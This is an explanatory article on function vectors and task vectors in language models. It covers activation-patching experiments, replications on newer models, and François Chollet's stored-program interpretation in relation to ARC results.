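# Function vectors, task vectors and the stored-program reading of language models

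## In-context learning and the inspection of a model's internal states

Function vectors and task vectors are patterns of activity inside a language model that represent a task. They form when a prompt contains a few examples of the task, such as words paired with their opposites. If researchers copy them into the model while it processes an unrelated prompt, the model will often perform the task on that prompt. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, and Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, found this independently. People disagree about what it shows. The general-computation reading is that the vectors are part of a reusable mechanism for inferring, representing and applying functions. The stored-program reading, which takes its terms from François Chollet's essay *How I think about LLM prompt engineering*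 (2023), is that the model looks up and blends programs it stored during training.

### Inside a transformer

Take this prompt:

> hot → cold, up → down, big →

A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and here a competent model puts most of the probability on "small". Tokens are words or pieces of words. In English most are whole words, but Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, count 27 tokens in a German title of twelve words. The model's weights are numbers set during training and used for every prompt. Its activations, which include function vectors, are the numbers it computes from a particular prompt, so they change from prompt to prompt.

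The standard design for a language model is the transformer, a stack of layers. Before the first layer, the model replaces each token with an embedding, which is a vector (a list of numbers). Tokens with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together. Each token position then has its own running vector, called the residual stream, which every layer adds to. GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter open model that both 2023 groups used, has 28 layers.

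The position that matters most in the example is the last arrow, because the model predicts the next token from there. Its vector starts out as little more than the embedding of "→". Todd and colleagues write the change at layer ℓ as

hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + mₗ + Σⱼ aₗⱼ

where hₗ₋₁ is the vector as the previous layer left it, aₗⱼ is the output of attention head number j in this layer, and mₗ is the output of the layer's feed-forward network. (The formula leaves out some rescaling steps.) Applied layer after layer, the rule makes the final vector equal to the original embedding plus everything that every head and every feed-forward network has added along the way. So it makes sense to ask what a single head contributed. It also means that when a researcher adds a vector from outside, the later layers process it just as they would process the output of an earlier layer.

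Attention heads move information between positions. At the last arrow, a head scores each position up to and including that one by taking the dot product of a vector derived from the last arrow and a vector derived from the position being scored, then scaling the result down. It converts the scores into positive weights that sum to 1 and uses them to compute a weighted sum of a further set of vectors, one per position (Jurafsky and Martin). If a head put a weight of 0.5 on "cold", 0.4 on "down" and a total of 0.1 on everything else, its output would be mostly a mixture of information from the two example answers. GPT-J has 448 heads, 16 in each layer, and each has its own learned parameters and so its own pattern of attention.

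The feed-forward network works on one position at a time. In its simplest form, it multiplies the vector at that position by a matrix, sets every negative result to zero and multiplies by a second matrix. Setting negatives to zero makes the operation non-linear, so the effect of adding a vector to the input depends on what the input already contained. This non-linearity matters a good deal for opposites.

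Only attention heads carry information between positions, so anything the last arrow's vector contains about "hot", "cold" or oppositeness must have come through them. This is why Todd and colleagues searched only the attention heads. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by an unembedding matrix to get one score for each token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities.

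### Performing a task from examples in the prompt

A model does in-context learning when it performs a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. Each example, such as "hot → cold", is called a demonstration. The prompt ends with a new input, such as "big", called the query, which is unrelated to the "query" in descriptions of attention. Jurafsky and Martin call this a kind of learning because the demonstrations improve the model's performance, although only the context and the activations change. The two readings disagree, among other things, about whether the model learns anything new in the process or only identifies a task it could already do.

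Experiments in this field rely on two stripped-down prompts. A zero-shot prompt has the query and no demonstrations:

> big →

Nothing here asks for an opposite, and a model might as well continue with "bigger" or "large". A shuffled-label prompt keeps the demonstrations but reassigns their outputs at random:

> hot → down, up → cold, big →

The words and the layout are the same as before, and the relation between input and output has gone.

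Shuffling the demonstrations' labels removes less information than one might expect. Todd and colleagues tested GPT-J on six tasks, counting only queries that it answered correctly when given ten correct demonstrations. It got 5.5% of these right with zero-shot prompts and 39.1% with shuffled-label prompts. A list of countries paired with the wrong capitals still suggests that the answer should be a capital, and the model may then supply the right one from its stored knowledge. Jurafsky and Martin similarly report that demonstrations with incorrect answers can still improve performance. A shuffled-label prompt is a fairly mild control because it disrupts the mapping but keeps the format and much of the vocabulary.

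One known mechanism behind in-context learning is the induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it. Given the sequence A B … A, it makes B more likely.

Strict copying of this kind gives the wrong answer in the running example, because the current token is "→" and the tokens that followed earlier arrows are "cold" and "down". Jurafsky and Martin describe a proposal by Olsson and colleagues that a looser version, which matches similar tokens as well as identical ones, might explain in-context learning more generally. They also cite an experiment in which disabling induction heads made models much worse at learning from demonstrations. This is evidence that the heads contribute, but it does not explain how a model gets from "big" to a word that appears nowhere in the prompt.

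### Testing whether an activation has an effect

A researcher could collect the last arrow's vector from hundreds of prompts, some about opposites and some about translation, and train a small classifier to tell the two apart. If the classifier succeeds, the vectors contain information about the task. But the model might not use that information, just as an engine's noise may reveal its speed without driving the wheels. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that such classifiers, called probes, find correlations between internal states and outputs, and that a claim about causes needs an intervention.

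Activation patching is the usual intervention. It replaces an internal state in one run of the model with a state from another run. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, set out the procedure, which for the running example goes like this:

1. Run the model on "hot → cold, up → down, big →" and save the vector at the last arrow after, say, layer 12.
2. Run the model on a different prompt, "wet →".
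3. When this second run reaches layer 12, overwrite the arrow's vector with the saved one and let the remaining layers finish.
4. Compare the output probabilities with those of an ordinary run on "wet →".

If the probability of "dry" goes up sharply, the saved vector caused the model to look for an opposite. If the probability of "small" goes up, the vector was carrying the answer to the first query, and the experiment provides little evidence about tasks. The two prompts need different queries so that these results can be distinguished. Hendel and colleagues took their vectors from prompts that ended in a dummy query for much the same reason.

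Patching can run in either direction. Copying a state from a prompt where the model succeeds into one where it fails tests whether that state is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying from the failing prompt into the successful one tests whether the original state was necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda use a toy circuit to show that the two tests can disagree. If the correct answer needs both component A and component B, restoring A alone achieves nothing because B is still wrong, but breaking A alone ruins the answer, so only the necessity test finds A. If either component is enough, restoring A brings the answer back, but breaking A changes nothing because B still produces the answer, so only the sufficiency test finds A.

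The second case occurs in real models. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads that take over when a researcher disables the head that normally performs the function, and cite a measurement in which the backup compensated for about 70% of the lost effect. The basic function-vector experiment tests whether inserting the vector is sufficient to make the model perform the task. It could succeed even if the model had other ways of doing the task and seldom relied on this one.

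A related method, ablation, replaces a component's output with zeros or its average value to see what the model can no longer do. Ablation is cruder than patching because a component's output may encode the prompt's language, topic and task, and ablation removes them all, while patching changes only what differs between the two prompts. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, patching between "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in" finds the parts of the model that deal with the specific landmark, but not those that would treat any landmark alike.

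The choice of prompts therefore determines what a result can show. "Wet →" on its own lacks the running prompt's demonstrations of opposites, its repeated layout, and any sign that the answer should be a single English word. A vector that restores the answer there may be supplying any of these. If the destination is a shuffled-label prompt instead, the two prompts differ only in the mapping. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that different measures of success and ways of corrupting the prompt could also lead to quite different conclusions about which components were important.

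Successful patching also does not establish where the model computed the information. A vector saved at layer 12 includes the results of all the layers before it, so the experiment identifies a point through which the information passes, but the model may have computed it much earlier.

### Decoding a vector into words

Researchers can also try to read a vector directly. The model normally applies the unembedding matrix only to the final vector, but researchers can apply it to a vector from an earlier layer, such as layer 12, and list the tokens with the highest scores. This is called the logit lens (a logit is a token's score before conversion to a probability).

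The results are suggestive but rather noisy. Hendel and colleagues decoded the vector for French-to-English translation in LLaMA 13B and found "English" and "equivalent" among the top ten tokens, though neither word had appeared in the prompt. The same ten included "Mason" and "Santi". The antonym vector that Todd and colleagues extracted from GPT-J decoded to "lesser", "counterpart", "wrong", "negate" and "destroy", which evoke reversal. Their English-to-French vector decoded to meaningless fragments but still worked when they inserted it.

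The top words a function vector decodes to are a poor guide to what the vector does. Todd and colleagues tested how much of a vector's effect lies in the words it decodes to by building substitutes that matched the original's decoded distribution. A substitute for the antonym vector that matched its top 100 tokens gave 4.8% accuracy on zero-shot prompts, against 48.2% for the original. Matching the entire vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens raised accuracy to 39.6%, but when the task was to put verbs into the past tense, the full match reached only 6.8%, against 19.7% for the original.

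One problem with the logit lens is that it assumes every layer represents information in the same coordinates as the final layer. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper on Anthropic's models, introduces a correction called the Jacobian lens. For each layer, this lens estimates how a small change in that layer's vector would shift the model's present and later outputs, averaged over a thousand prompts. It applies the estimate to the vector before the unembedding, which recovers meaningful words from earlier layers than the logit lens can. The basic version finds only concepts that correspond to single tokens, and its output for roughly the first third of the model is largely uninterpretable.

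### Word-vector arithmetic

Both readings start from a discovery about word embeddings that is older than the transformer. In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues at Google found that they could solve analogies by adding and subtracting word vectors: king − man + woman lands close to queen. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of dimensions without labels, but two invented ones are enough to show the arithmetic. Let the first number stand for royalty and the second for femaleness:

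| Word | Vector |
|---|---|
| king | (0.9, 0.1) |
| man | (0.1, 0.1) |
| woman | (0.1, 0.9) |
| queen | (0.9, 0.8) |

Then king − man + woman = (0.9 − 0.1 + 0.1, 0.1 − 0.1 + 0.9) = (0.9, 0.9). No word is exactly at this point, but queen is the nearest. The difference woman − man = (0, 0.8) is useful because adding it to other male nouns should also give points near their female equivalents. In effect, one fixed vector performs a task that nobody trained the system to do.

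Opposites show that a function vector cannot be just another such offset. For one offset v to work in both directions, hot + v would have to equal cold and cold + v would have to equal hot, which is possible only if v is zero and the two words are the same. For example, if "hot" is at 3 on a line and "cold" is at −3, the offset from hot to cold is −6, and adding it to "cold" gives −9, which is further from "hot" than before. Todd and colleagues make this argument and point out that a single antonym vector inserted into GPT-J does produce opposites in both directions. Some non-linear step in the layers after the insertion must therefore make the vector's effect depend on the word.

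Both sides agree on this. Chollet also holds that language models have gone well beyond fixed offsets, to complex non-linear functions that he calls vector programs. The disagreement is over where the non-linear step comes from and whether the model can build one it did not already have.

The term "task vector" is confusing because it has two meanings. Ilharco and colleagues coined it for a direction in weight space, computed by training a model further on a task and subtracting the old weights from the new. Hendel and colleagues knew of this usage and reused the name for an activation. In GPT-J, their task vector has a few thousand entries and acts only in the run where someone inserts it. The weight-space kind has an entry for each of the model's six billion parameters, and adding it to the weights changes how the model processes every prompt.

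## The 2023 experiments that captured a task in a single vector

Todd and colleagues and Hendel and colleagues both posted preprints in October 2023. Hendel and colleagues copied the whole residual-stream vector at the last token of one prompt, at one layer, and used this "task vector" to overwrite the vector at the same place in a new prompt. Todd and colleagues built a "function vector" from the outputs of only a few attention heads, averaged over many prompts, and added it to the activity the new prompt had already produced. Both groups used open models with between 2.8 and 70 billion parameters, which are far weaker than today's models.

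### Separating learning from application

Hendel and colleagues started from an idea in learning theory. A conventional learning algorithm uses its training examples to pick one function from a family, and then no longer needs the examples. If you fit a straight line to a hundred points, you can throw away the points and keep the slope and intercept.

In-context learning could work without a summary of the task. The demonstrations are still in the prompt when the model answers, and attention heads can read them at every layer. The model could, for instance, compare "big" with each earlier input and adapt the answer that went with the most similar one.

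The hypothesis was that the model does form a summary. With S for the demonstrations, x for the query and T for the model, it reads

T([S, x]) = f(x; θ), where θ = A(S)

Here A is the part of the computation that turns the demonstrations into a vector θ, and f is the part that applies θ to the query. This split requires that θ not depend on the query and that f use the demonstrations only through θ. Hendel and colleagues proposed that the first L layers compute θ at the last arrow and the remaining layers apply it.

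An ordinary run can't test this, because the early layers can attend to the query and the late layers can attend to the demonstrations. The solution was activation patching between two runs. In the paper's example, the task is to name the colour of a food:

1. Run the model on "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Plum →" and save the vector at the last arrow after layer L. Plum is a dummy query, so the saved vector can't contain anything about the real one.
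2. Run the model on "Corn →" alone, so that the later layers have no demonstrations to read.
3. Patch the saved vector over the arrow's at layer L. The correct answer is "Yellow".

The vector at "Corn" stays unchanged, and heads in the later layers can still carry information from it to the last position, where it combines with θ. The second token could be anything, since the saved vector replaces its vector. Hendel and colleagues also tried keeping the real query in the first run and blocking attention to it, but this worked poorly.

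The theory doesn't determine L, so Hendel and colleagues tried different layers on a development set and kept the most accurate one. Accuracy peaked at an intermediate layer, and at a similar layer in models of quite different sizes. This is consistent with the hypothesis. A vector from a very early layer contains little information from the demonstrations. By a very late layer, the model has probably started computing the colour of a plum, and few layers remain to compute the colour of corn.

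### Results on 18 tasks

The 18 tasks fell into four groups: operations on letters and lists, translation, English word forms and antonyms, and factual knowledge such as capital cities. Every answer was a single token. The seven models were GPT-J, three sizes of LLaMA and three sizes of Pythia. On average across the tasks, the two-run procedure kept around 80 to 90% of the accuracy the models had with demonstrations in the prompt. With the query alone and no vector, they reached 10 to 20%.

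These averages cover some very different cases, as a few of the results for LLaMA 13B show:

| Task | Query alone | Query with task vector | Demonstrations in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present to past tense | 1% | 100% | 98% |
| Next letter of the alphabet | 31% | 100% | 94% |
| Antonyms | 19% | 74% | 80% |
| French to English | 25% | 54% | 72% |
| Previous letter of the alphabet | 5% | 34% | 50% |
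| First item of a list | 77% | 100% | 100% |

The past-tense result is very clear, because the model almost never did the task without help and always did it with the vector. On the next-letter task, the vector did better than the demonstrations, as it did in GPT-J (100% against 86%). The task of giving the first item of a list is poor evidence, because the model mostly did this without help, and the larger LLaMA 30B did so 96% of the time. The vector worked poorly for some tasks. The smallest Pythia model translated 76% of English words into Spanish with demonstrations and 26% with only the vector.

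If θ represents the task, it should hardly change when the demonstrations or the dummy query change. To check this, Hendel and colleagues made 50 vectors for each task in LLaMA 7B, each from different demonstrations and a different dummy query. They plotted the vectors with t-SNE, a method that reduces long vectors to two dimensions and is designed to keep similar ones close together. Each task formed its own cluster, and related tasks tended to be neighbours. The original vectors were also closer together within a task than between tasks.

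The clusters are weaker evidence than the patching because, like probes, they show only a correlation. Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, found that probing and patching results can differ. Their prompts marked each input with "Q:" and each output with "A:". A probe could identify the task almost perfectly from the vector at any of these formatting tokens. But when the researchers copied the vectors into a new prompt, only the one at the final colon, just before the answer, reliably made the model perform the task.

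### Demonstrations for one task, a vector for another

In the two-run procedure, the later layers have no access to the demonstrations, but they might use them if they were available. Hendel and colleagues tested this by giving the model demonstrations of one task and a vector for a conflicting one.

A prompt might give demonstrations such as "go → went" and end with "eat →". At layer L, the experimenter overwrites the vector at the last arrow with a task vector for turning verbs into gerunds. The model should then answer "ate" if its later layers use the demonstrations, or "eating" if they use the task vector.

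With demonstrations of the past tense and an inserted vector for the gerund, the model gave the gerund 95% of the time. Without the vector, it gave the past tense 96% of the time. The results for the other two pairs of tasks were less decisive. With demonstrations of the next letter and a vector for upper case, the model gave the upper-case letter 77% of the time. With demonstrations of picking the last item in a list and a vector for picking the first, it picked the first item 78% of the time. Hendel and colleagues thought that imperfections in the vectors probably explained the shortfall and that the conflicting demonstrations might have added to it.

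The gerund result is more reliable evidence than the list result. LLaMA 13B never produced gerunds from a bare query, so the inserted vector must have caused them. But the model tended to pick the first item of a list by default, so it might have gone back to doing so just because the insertion erased whatever the arrow's vector held about "last".

Even the gerund test doesn't settle whether the later layers draw on the demonstrations in an unmodified run, because overwriting the arrow's vector both adds the gerund task and deletes everything the arrow had gathered about the past tense up to layer L. The test shows only that the later layers don't rebuild a task from the demonstrations once something else has replaced it.

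### Building a function vector from attention heads

Todd and colleagues began with a similar experiment. They averaged the last token's vector at layer 12 of GPT-J over a set of antonym prompts and added the average to zero-shot prompts. The model then gave the right opposite 24.3% of the time. The average therefore contained some information about antonyms, but also everything else that the earlier layers had written at that position. To isolate the antonym information, they looked for it in the attention heads.

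Their prompts had ten demonstrations in the "Q:" and "A:" format, so the last token was a colon. The arrows in the running example make the method easier to follow.

The first step is to find each head's average output on antonym prompts:

āₗⱼ(t) = (1 / |Pₜ|) Σ aₗⱼ(p), summed over all prompts p in Pₜ

Here t is the task, Pₜ is a set of 100 correct prompts for it, and aₗⱼ(p) is the output of head j in layer ℓ at the last token of prompt p. Each prompt uses different words, so anything specific to "big" or "hot" should mostly average out, leaving what the antonym prompts have in common.

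The second step measures how much each head matters. Take the shuffled-label prompt "hot → down, up → cold, big →", and call it p̃. The correct answer, y, is "small". Run the model on p̃ twice, once normally and once with the head's output replaced by its average from the correct prompts. The head's causal indirect effect is the change in the probability of the correct answer:

CIE = f(p̃ | aₗⱼ := āₗⱼ(t))[y] − f(p̃)[y]

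Here f(p̃)[y] is the probability that the model assigns to y after p̃. If the replacement raised the probability of "small" from 0.20 to 0.24, the effect would be 0.04. Todd and colleagues averaged this effect over 25 shuffled prompts per task, then over the 18 tasks they used to rank GPT-J's heads. The top head averaged about 0.053, so no head comes close to restoring a task by itself.

The third step is to take the ten heads with the largest average effects and add up their average outputs on antonym prompts:

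vₜ = Σ āₗⱼ(t), summed over the ten heads

This is the function vector for antonyms. To use it, one adds it to the last token's vector at a single layer:

h′ₗ = hₗ + vₜ

The ranking averages over tasks, so the same ten heads supply the function vector for antonyms, capital cities and French translation, and only their average outputs differ from task to task. Todd and colleagues stopped at ten of GPT-J's 448 heads because accuracy on most tasks had levelled off at that number. They used a similar proportion in larger models, up to 100 of the 5,120 heads in Llama 2 70B.

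At the last token, the ten heads attend mostly to the outputs of the demonstrations, which here would be words like "cold" and "down". Induction heads would do much the same, but only three of the ten clearly behaved like induction heads when Todd and colleagues tested them on random sequences of repeated tokens.

The ten heads are in different layers (the three induction-like ones are in layers 8, 12 and 24), but Todd and colleagues add their summed output at a single layer, layer 9 in the main GPT-J experiments. The justification is that every layer adds to the same running vector, so nearby layers share roughly the same coordinates. As a check, they also added each head's average output at its own layer. This gave about the same zero-shot accuracy for most tasks, lower accuracy for English to French and higher accuracy for the past tense.

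### Accuracy with a function vector

The main results cover six tasks: antonyms, capitalising a word, capital cities, English to French, the past tense and plurals. Todd and colleagues inserted each function vector about a third of the way through the model.

| Model | Zero-shot | Zero-shot with function vector | Shuffled labels | Shuffled labels with function vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
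| GPT-NeoX (20 billion parameters) | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2 70B | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

With the function vector added, GPT-J is almost as accurate on shuffled-label prompts as on correctly labeled ones, but it is far less accurate on zero-shot prompts. Shuffled-label prompts already supply the format and much of the vocabulary. The difference between the two settings is much smaller in Llama 2 70B.

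Selecting heads made a large difference. When Todd and colleagues added the average of the whole last-token vector instead, GPT-J's zero-shot accuracy rose only to 9.5%. Hendel and colleagues had much more success with whole vectors, but they overwrote the existing vector instead of adding to it, and they searched for the best layer, so we can't tell from the two sets of figures which kind of vector is better.

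In a separate zero-shot measurement on GPT-J, accuracy varied by task, from 83.2% for capital cities to 19.7% for the past tense. On 34 further tasks, accuracy averaged 46.1% for GPT-J and 74.2% for Llama 2 70B. Many of these tasks involve picking an item out of the prompt, such as the last word in a list or the name of a person in a sentence. Todd and colleagues had ranked the heads only on tasks where the answer does not appear in the prompt, so the same heads' success at picking out items suggests that they carry fairly general task information. In GPT-J, however, the vectors had little effect on finding synonyms, judging the sentiment of film reviews, putting a word's first letter into lower case or naming an athlete's sport.

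These figures count only queries that the model got right with ten demonstrations, so 57.5% is a share of those successes. If a model got 80 out of 100 queries right with demonstrations, 57.5% would mean 46 right answers. In an appendix, Todd and colleagues removed this filter for GPT-J and found nearly the same effects, with slightly lower accuracy on a few tasks. They also excluded any task on which the model, even with ten demonstrations, did little better than always giving the most common answer. That is sensible for studying how in-context learning succeeds, but it means that all these results concern tasks the model could already do from a few examples.

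When an answer was several tokens long, only the first token had to match, but the model got no credit for a near miss. With the French vector, for example, GPT-J mistranslated "wolf", although pieces of the right answer, "loup", were among the tokens whose probability had risen most.

Function vectors worked best in the early and middle layers and had almost no effect from about two-thirds of the way through the model. Todd and colleagues gave this as one reason to think that function vectors are more than word-vector offsets.

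### Other formats and ordinary sentences

To test whether vectors extracted from "Q:" and "A:" prompts work in other formats, Todd and colleagues wrote 20 other templates, including "question: … answer: …", "In: … Out: …" and "x: … f(x): …", and inserted the original vectors into GPT-J. Average accuracy on the six tasks rose from 6.2% to 40.0% on zero-shot prompts and from 32.3% to 76.2% on shuffled-label prompts. Most of the effect survived the change of format, although accuracy was lower than with the original template and varied more, with a standard deviation of almost 17 points on zero-shot prompts.

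They then tried ordinary sentences. These are some of the results for the antonym vector in GPT-J:

| Sentence, with a word in place of x | Without the vector | With the vector |
|---|---|---|
| The word "x", means | 1.5% | 55.2% |
| When I think of x, I usually | 0.0% | 61.1% |
| The word x can be understood as a synonym for | 2.4% | 52.7% |

The prompt in the last row calls for a synonym of "erroneous", but GPT-J with the vector completed it with "correct". For another prompt, which leads up to a dictionary definition of "marriage", it gave "divorce".

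Other vectors had similar effects. With the vector for capital cities, GPT-J continued a sentence about a visit to Belarus by mentioning Minsk. With the French vector, it explained that "daily" means "tous les jours", and sometimes kept writing in French after translating the word. The demonstrations had shown only single words, so this vector must have contained something broader than word-for-word translation.

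This test was easier than the zero-shot one because Todd and colleagues added the vector again at each new token and counted an answer as correct if it appeared anywhere in the first five tokens (ten for capital cities). Some combinations of prompt and vector still did badly. After "When I think of x, I usually", the French vector produced the translation only 19.0% of the time, and the past-tense vector produced the past tense only 16.1% of the time.

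Todd and colleagues took these results to suggest that models use a similar representation of the task when they predict ordinary text. The experiment shows only that the later layers respond to the vector in the middle of an ordinary sentence. Showing that GPT-J produces such a vector on its own when it processes a sentence that calls for an antonym would require looking for the vector there.

### Repeating the experiments on newer models

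Together, the two groups tested eleven models. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested function vectors, task vectors and one unrelated method on up to 36 models from 14 families. They tested both kinds of vector on 11 word-pair tasks and tried inserting them at every layer to find the best one. For function vectors, they also tried building the vector from between 2 and 1,024 attention heads and multiplying it by up to 64. They reported large differences between models across the three methods, and many models showed no improvement.

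Others have had more success with newer models. Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind repeated the task-vector procedure on three sizes of Gemma 3. It worked on 12 of 14 simple tasks, and vectors from prompts with more demonstrations worked better. The two exceptions both involved counting, such as counting how many words in a short list were colours. The main findings also held in Qwen3.

Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, compared both kinds of vector on four models, with eight demonstrations. Their results for translation show how much depends on the model:

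| Model | Demonstrations in the prompt | Task vector | Function vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 70% | 44% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71% | 53% | 64% |

The task vector result shows that Qwen3 4B has something like a compact representation of translation, which the function vector recipe missed. The failures that Da Silva and colleagues found should therefore be read with caution, since a failed insertion can mean either that there was no vector to find or that the experimenter looked in the wrong heads. The successes are easier to interpret, and there are now enough of them to rule out a quirk of GPT-J and LLaMA. However, recipes tuned on one model have not reliably worked on others.

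### Limits that the two groups acknowledged

Hendel and colleagues said their tasks were relatively simple and their answers only one token long. They expected that harder uses of in-context learning, such as arithmetic reasoning, might need more than a single vector. That looks right so far. Qwen3 8B reversed 67% of Xiong and colleagues' sequences with demonstrations in the prompt, but only 9% with a task vector. In Li and colleagues' tests on tasks that required several different operations in a row, the vector often produced the first answer and then lost its effect.

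Hendel and colleagues also said they couldn't explain how the model forms the vector or uses it. Todd and colleagues got somewhat further on how it forms, identifying heads that carry the information and showing that these attend mainly to the demonstrated outputs. But the experiments don't show how a model gets from outputs such as "cold" and "down" to a vector that stands for opposites. Todd and colleagues described a function vector as triggering a procedure rather than carrying it out, but they did not identify the procedure that turns "big" into "small" or establish whether the model already had it before reading the prompt.

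## The view that models fetch and run stored programs

A function vector triggers a procedure that turns "big" into "small", but the 2023 experiments did not show where that procedure comes from. François Chollet, who created the deep learning library Keras, thinks that training leaves a model with a huge stock of such procedures and that the model uses the prompt to look one up. He published this view in an October 2023 essay, shortly before both papers came out.

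### A database of vector programs

Chollet starts from the word-vector arithmetic of 2013. Training only rewarded placing words that occur together near each other, but it also produced useful offsets between vectors, including one from wild animals to the nearest pet. He argues that transformers work on the same principle. Attention gives more weight to vectors that already match, so related tokens move closer together, and each layer refines the space that the previous layer built.

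This is a simplification, since a head can also learn to match things that aren't alike, as when the last arrow attends to "cold". But Chollet's conclusion requires only that useful functions arise as by-products of learning to predict text, and that a model with dozens of layers and billions of parameters can hold far more complicated functions than an offset. These functions are his vector programs, and each maps points in the embedding space to other points in the same space. He says there are millions of them but doesn't explain how to count them.

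A prompt then works like a search query. Part of it is a program key, which picks out a program, and the rest supplies the program's inputs. Chollet's example is:

> rewrite the following poem in the style of Shakespeare: …my poem…

The phrase "rewrite this in the style of" is the key, which points to a location in the space of programs. "Shakespeare" and the poem are the inputs, and the model outputs the result of running the program on them.

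The example leaves open how general a stored program is. Here the poet's name is an input, so a prompt asking for Emily Dickinson's style would fetch the same program with a different name. Elsewhere in the essay, Chollet writes the program as "write_this_in_style_of_shakespeare", with the name built in, which suggests a separate program for each poet. A model with one program per poet could imitate only those poets and perhaps some mixtures of them, while a model with a single style program might be able to imitate a poet it first learns about from the prompt. The more general the stored programs are, the less Chollet's view differs from the claim that models have general machinery for applying functions.

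Chollet describes a continuous and interpolative database, in which every prompt corresponds to some point, whereas an ordinary database returns nothing when no entry matches the query. "Lyrically rephrase this text in the style of x" corresponds to a point close to the original key, and the program there behaves almost the same way. Other prompts correspond to points between entries. Suppose a model has one program for plain modern prose and another for Elizabethan prose. A point between them might give mildly archaic prose, even if the training data contained nothing quite like it. You can therefore get more out of the database than went into it, though Chollet warns that some of it will be inaccurate or meaningless. This makes the view harder to refute, because showing that a model can perform a task with no exact precedent in its training data isn't enough.

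Chollet also argues that models don't understand their instructions, because swapping "rewrite" for "rephrase" changes the result even though both words convey the same information about the task. This argument is weaker, because people respond to wording too, and so would a model that inferred tasks by a general but noisy method.

He calls the database "only a mental model" and recommends keeping several such models. The essay reports no experiments, so its value depends on how well it fits other people's results.

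### Function vectors as addresses

Chollet's examples are all instructions, and the essay doesn't discuss prompts made of demonstrations. The link to function vectors is therefore an inference, though an easy one to make:

| In Chollet's essay | In the antonym experiment |
|---|---|
| Program key | The demonstrations, "hot → cold, up → down" |
| Location the key points to | The function vector |
| Program input | "big" |
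| Running the program | The layers after the insertion |
| Output | "small" |

This view fits the evidence well. The vector is tiny compared with the model, and the non-linear step that opposites require has to come from the later layers. Hendel and colleagues' experiment with conflicting tasks also looks like a lookup. When they replaced the past-tense vector with the gerund vector, the model nearly always performed the gerund task, as if it had run the program stored at a new address.

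Every computation in a transformer uses weights stored during training, so calling a program "stored" is informative only if it means that the model already had a routine for this particular task, or for similar tasks on either side of it.

Two models could both answer "small" in different ways. One has a specific routine for opposites, and the vector switches it on. The other has a general routine that works out how the demonstrated outputs relate to their inputs and applies the same relation to a new word, and its vector describes that relation. Copying each model's vector into the prompt "wet →" would produce "dry" in both cases. Telling the models apart would require testing them on a relation absent from both models' training data.

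### Familiar tasks and new ones

In December 2024 Chollet summarized his view as "memorize, fetch, apply". A model that works this way can become very good at anything its training covered well, but it can't pick up a new skill from the prompt. A forum post, *Francois Chollet on the limitations of LLMs in reasoning*, quotes him making the same distinction between retrieving "program templates" for known tasks and adapting to novelty. He says there that language models can't adapt, at least until someone uses them in a search loop or something similar.

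His test for adaptation is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC, later ARC-AGI), a collection of puzzles from 2019. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes each puzzle as a few pairs of coloured grids, typically three, followed by a new input grid whose output the solver must work out. The layout is the same as in "hot → cold, up → down, big →", but each puzzle has its own rule, which its author devised to be unlike the others, so there should be no stored program to fetch.

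For years the results supported Chollet. According to The Decoder, he observed that language models had grown enormously but had reached only about 10% by GPT-4.5, while people consistently scored above 95%. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2024, he said he was "pretty skeptical" that a language model would reach 80% within a year.

OpenAI's o3 reached 87.5% that December. Mitchell (2024) reports in *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* that OpenAI had fine-tuned o3 on 300 of the public training puzzles. For each test puzzle, o3 produced 1,024 separate attempts, each with a long chain of thought (written intermediate steps), and submitted the most common answer. This cost an estimated several thousand dollars per puzzle. With six attempts, at $20 per puzzle, o3 scored 75.7%.

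Chollet called o3 a "genuine breakthrough" that could adapt to tasks it had never encountered. He thought it did this by performing "natural language program search and execution within token space". By this he meant that o3 tried many possible chains of thought, presumably guided by some kind of evaluator, much as a chess program explores possible moves. Each step could still use stored programs, but the chain combined them in a way that might not have appeared in training, so the whole chain was a new program written for that puzzle.

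OpenAI had not published how o3 worked, so this was speculation. Mitchell quotes Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, who speculated instead that o1 and o3 might be "just the forward passes from one language model", with no separate search. Mitchell doubted whether o3 was using the kind of abstraction Chollet had designed the puzzles to measure. A system might solve a puzzle about shapes without being able to apply the concept behind it elsewhere.

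### Chollet's position in 2026

By January 2026, Chollet and colleagues were treating all reasoning models in roughly this way. They interpreted a chain of thought as a natural-language program that transforms one internal state of the model into another, so a longer chain is a longer program with more room to check and revise. On one ARC puzzle, Gemini 3 Pro used 96 reasoning tokens, while the more deliberate Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000. The 2023 essay had cited "think step by step" as a prefix that adds no information about the task. In the later account, the prefix can still matter a lot because it leads the model to write a program instead of only fetching one.

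They call such methods refinement loops, which produce a candidate program, get feedback on it, improve it and repeat. The program can be text, computer code or even the weights of a network. CompressARC, for example, starts from random weights and trains on a single puzzle until it can answer it. It solves 20% of the puzzles in the original evaluation set. It has no stored programs from earlier training, so it must work out each solution on the spot. But it does so by changing its weights, whereas in-context learning leaves them unchanged.

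Chollet and colleagues still argue that reasoning models can reliably automate a task only if the training data covered the domain well and the answers can be checked. Mathematics and programming competitions meet both conditions. The researchers believe human reasoning doesn't depend on knowledge in the same way, but they offer no evidence for this.

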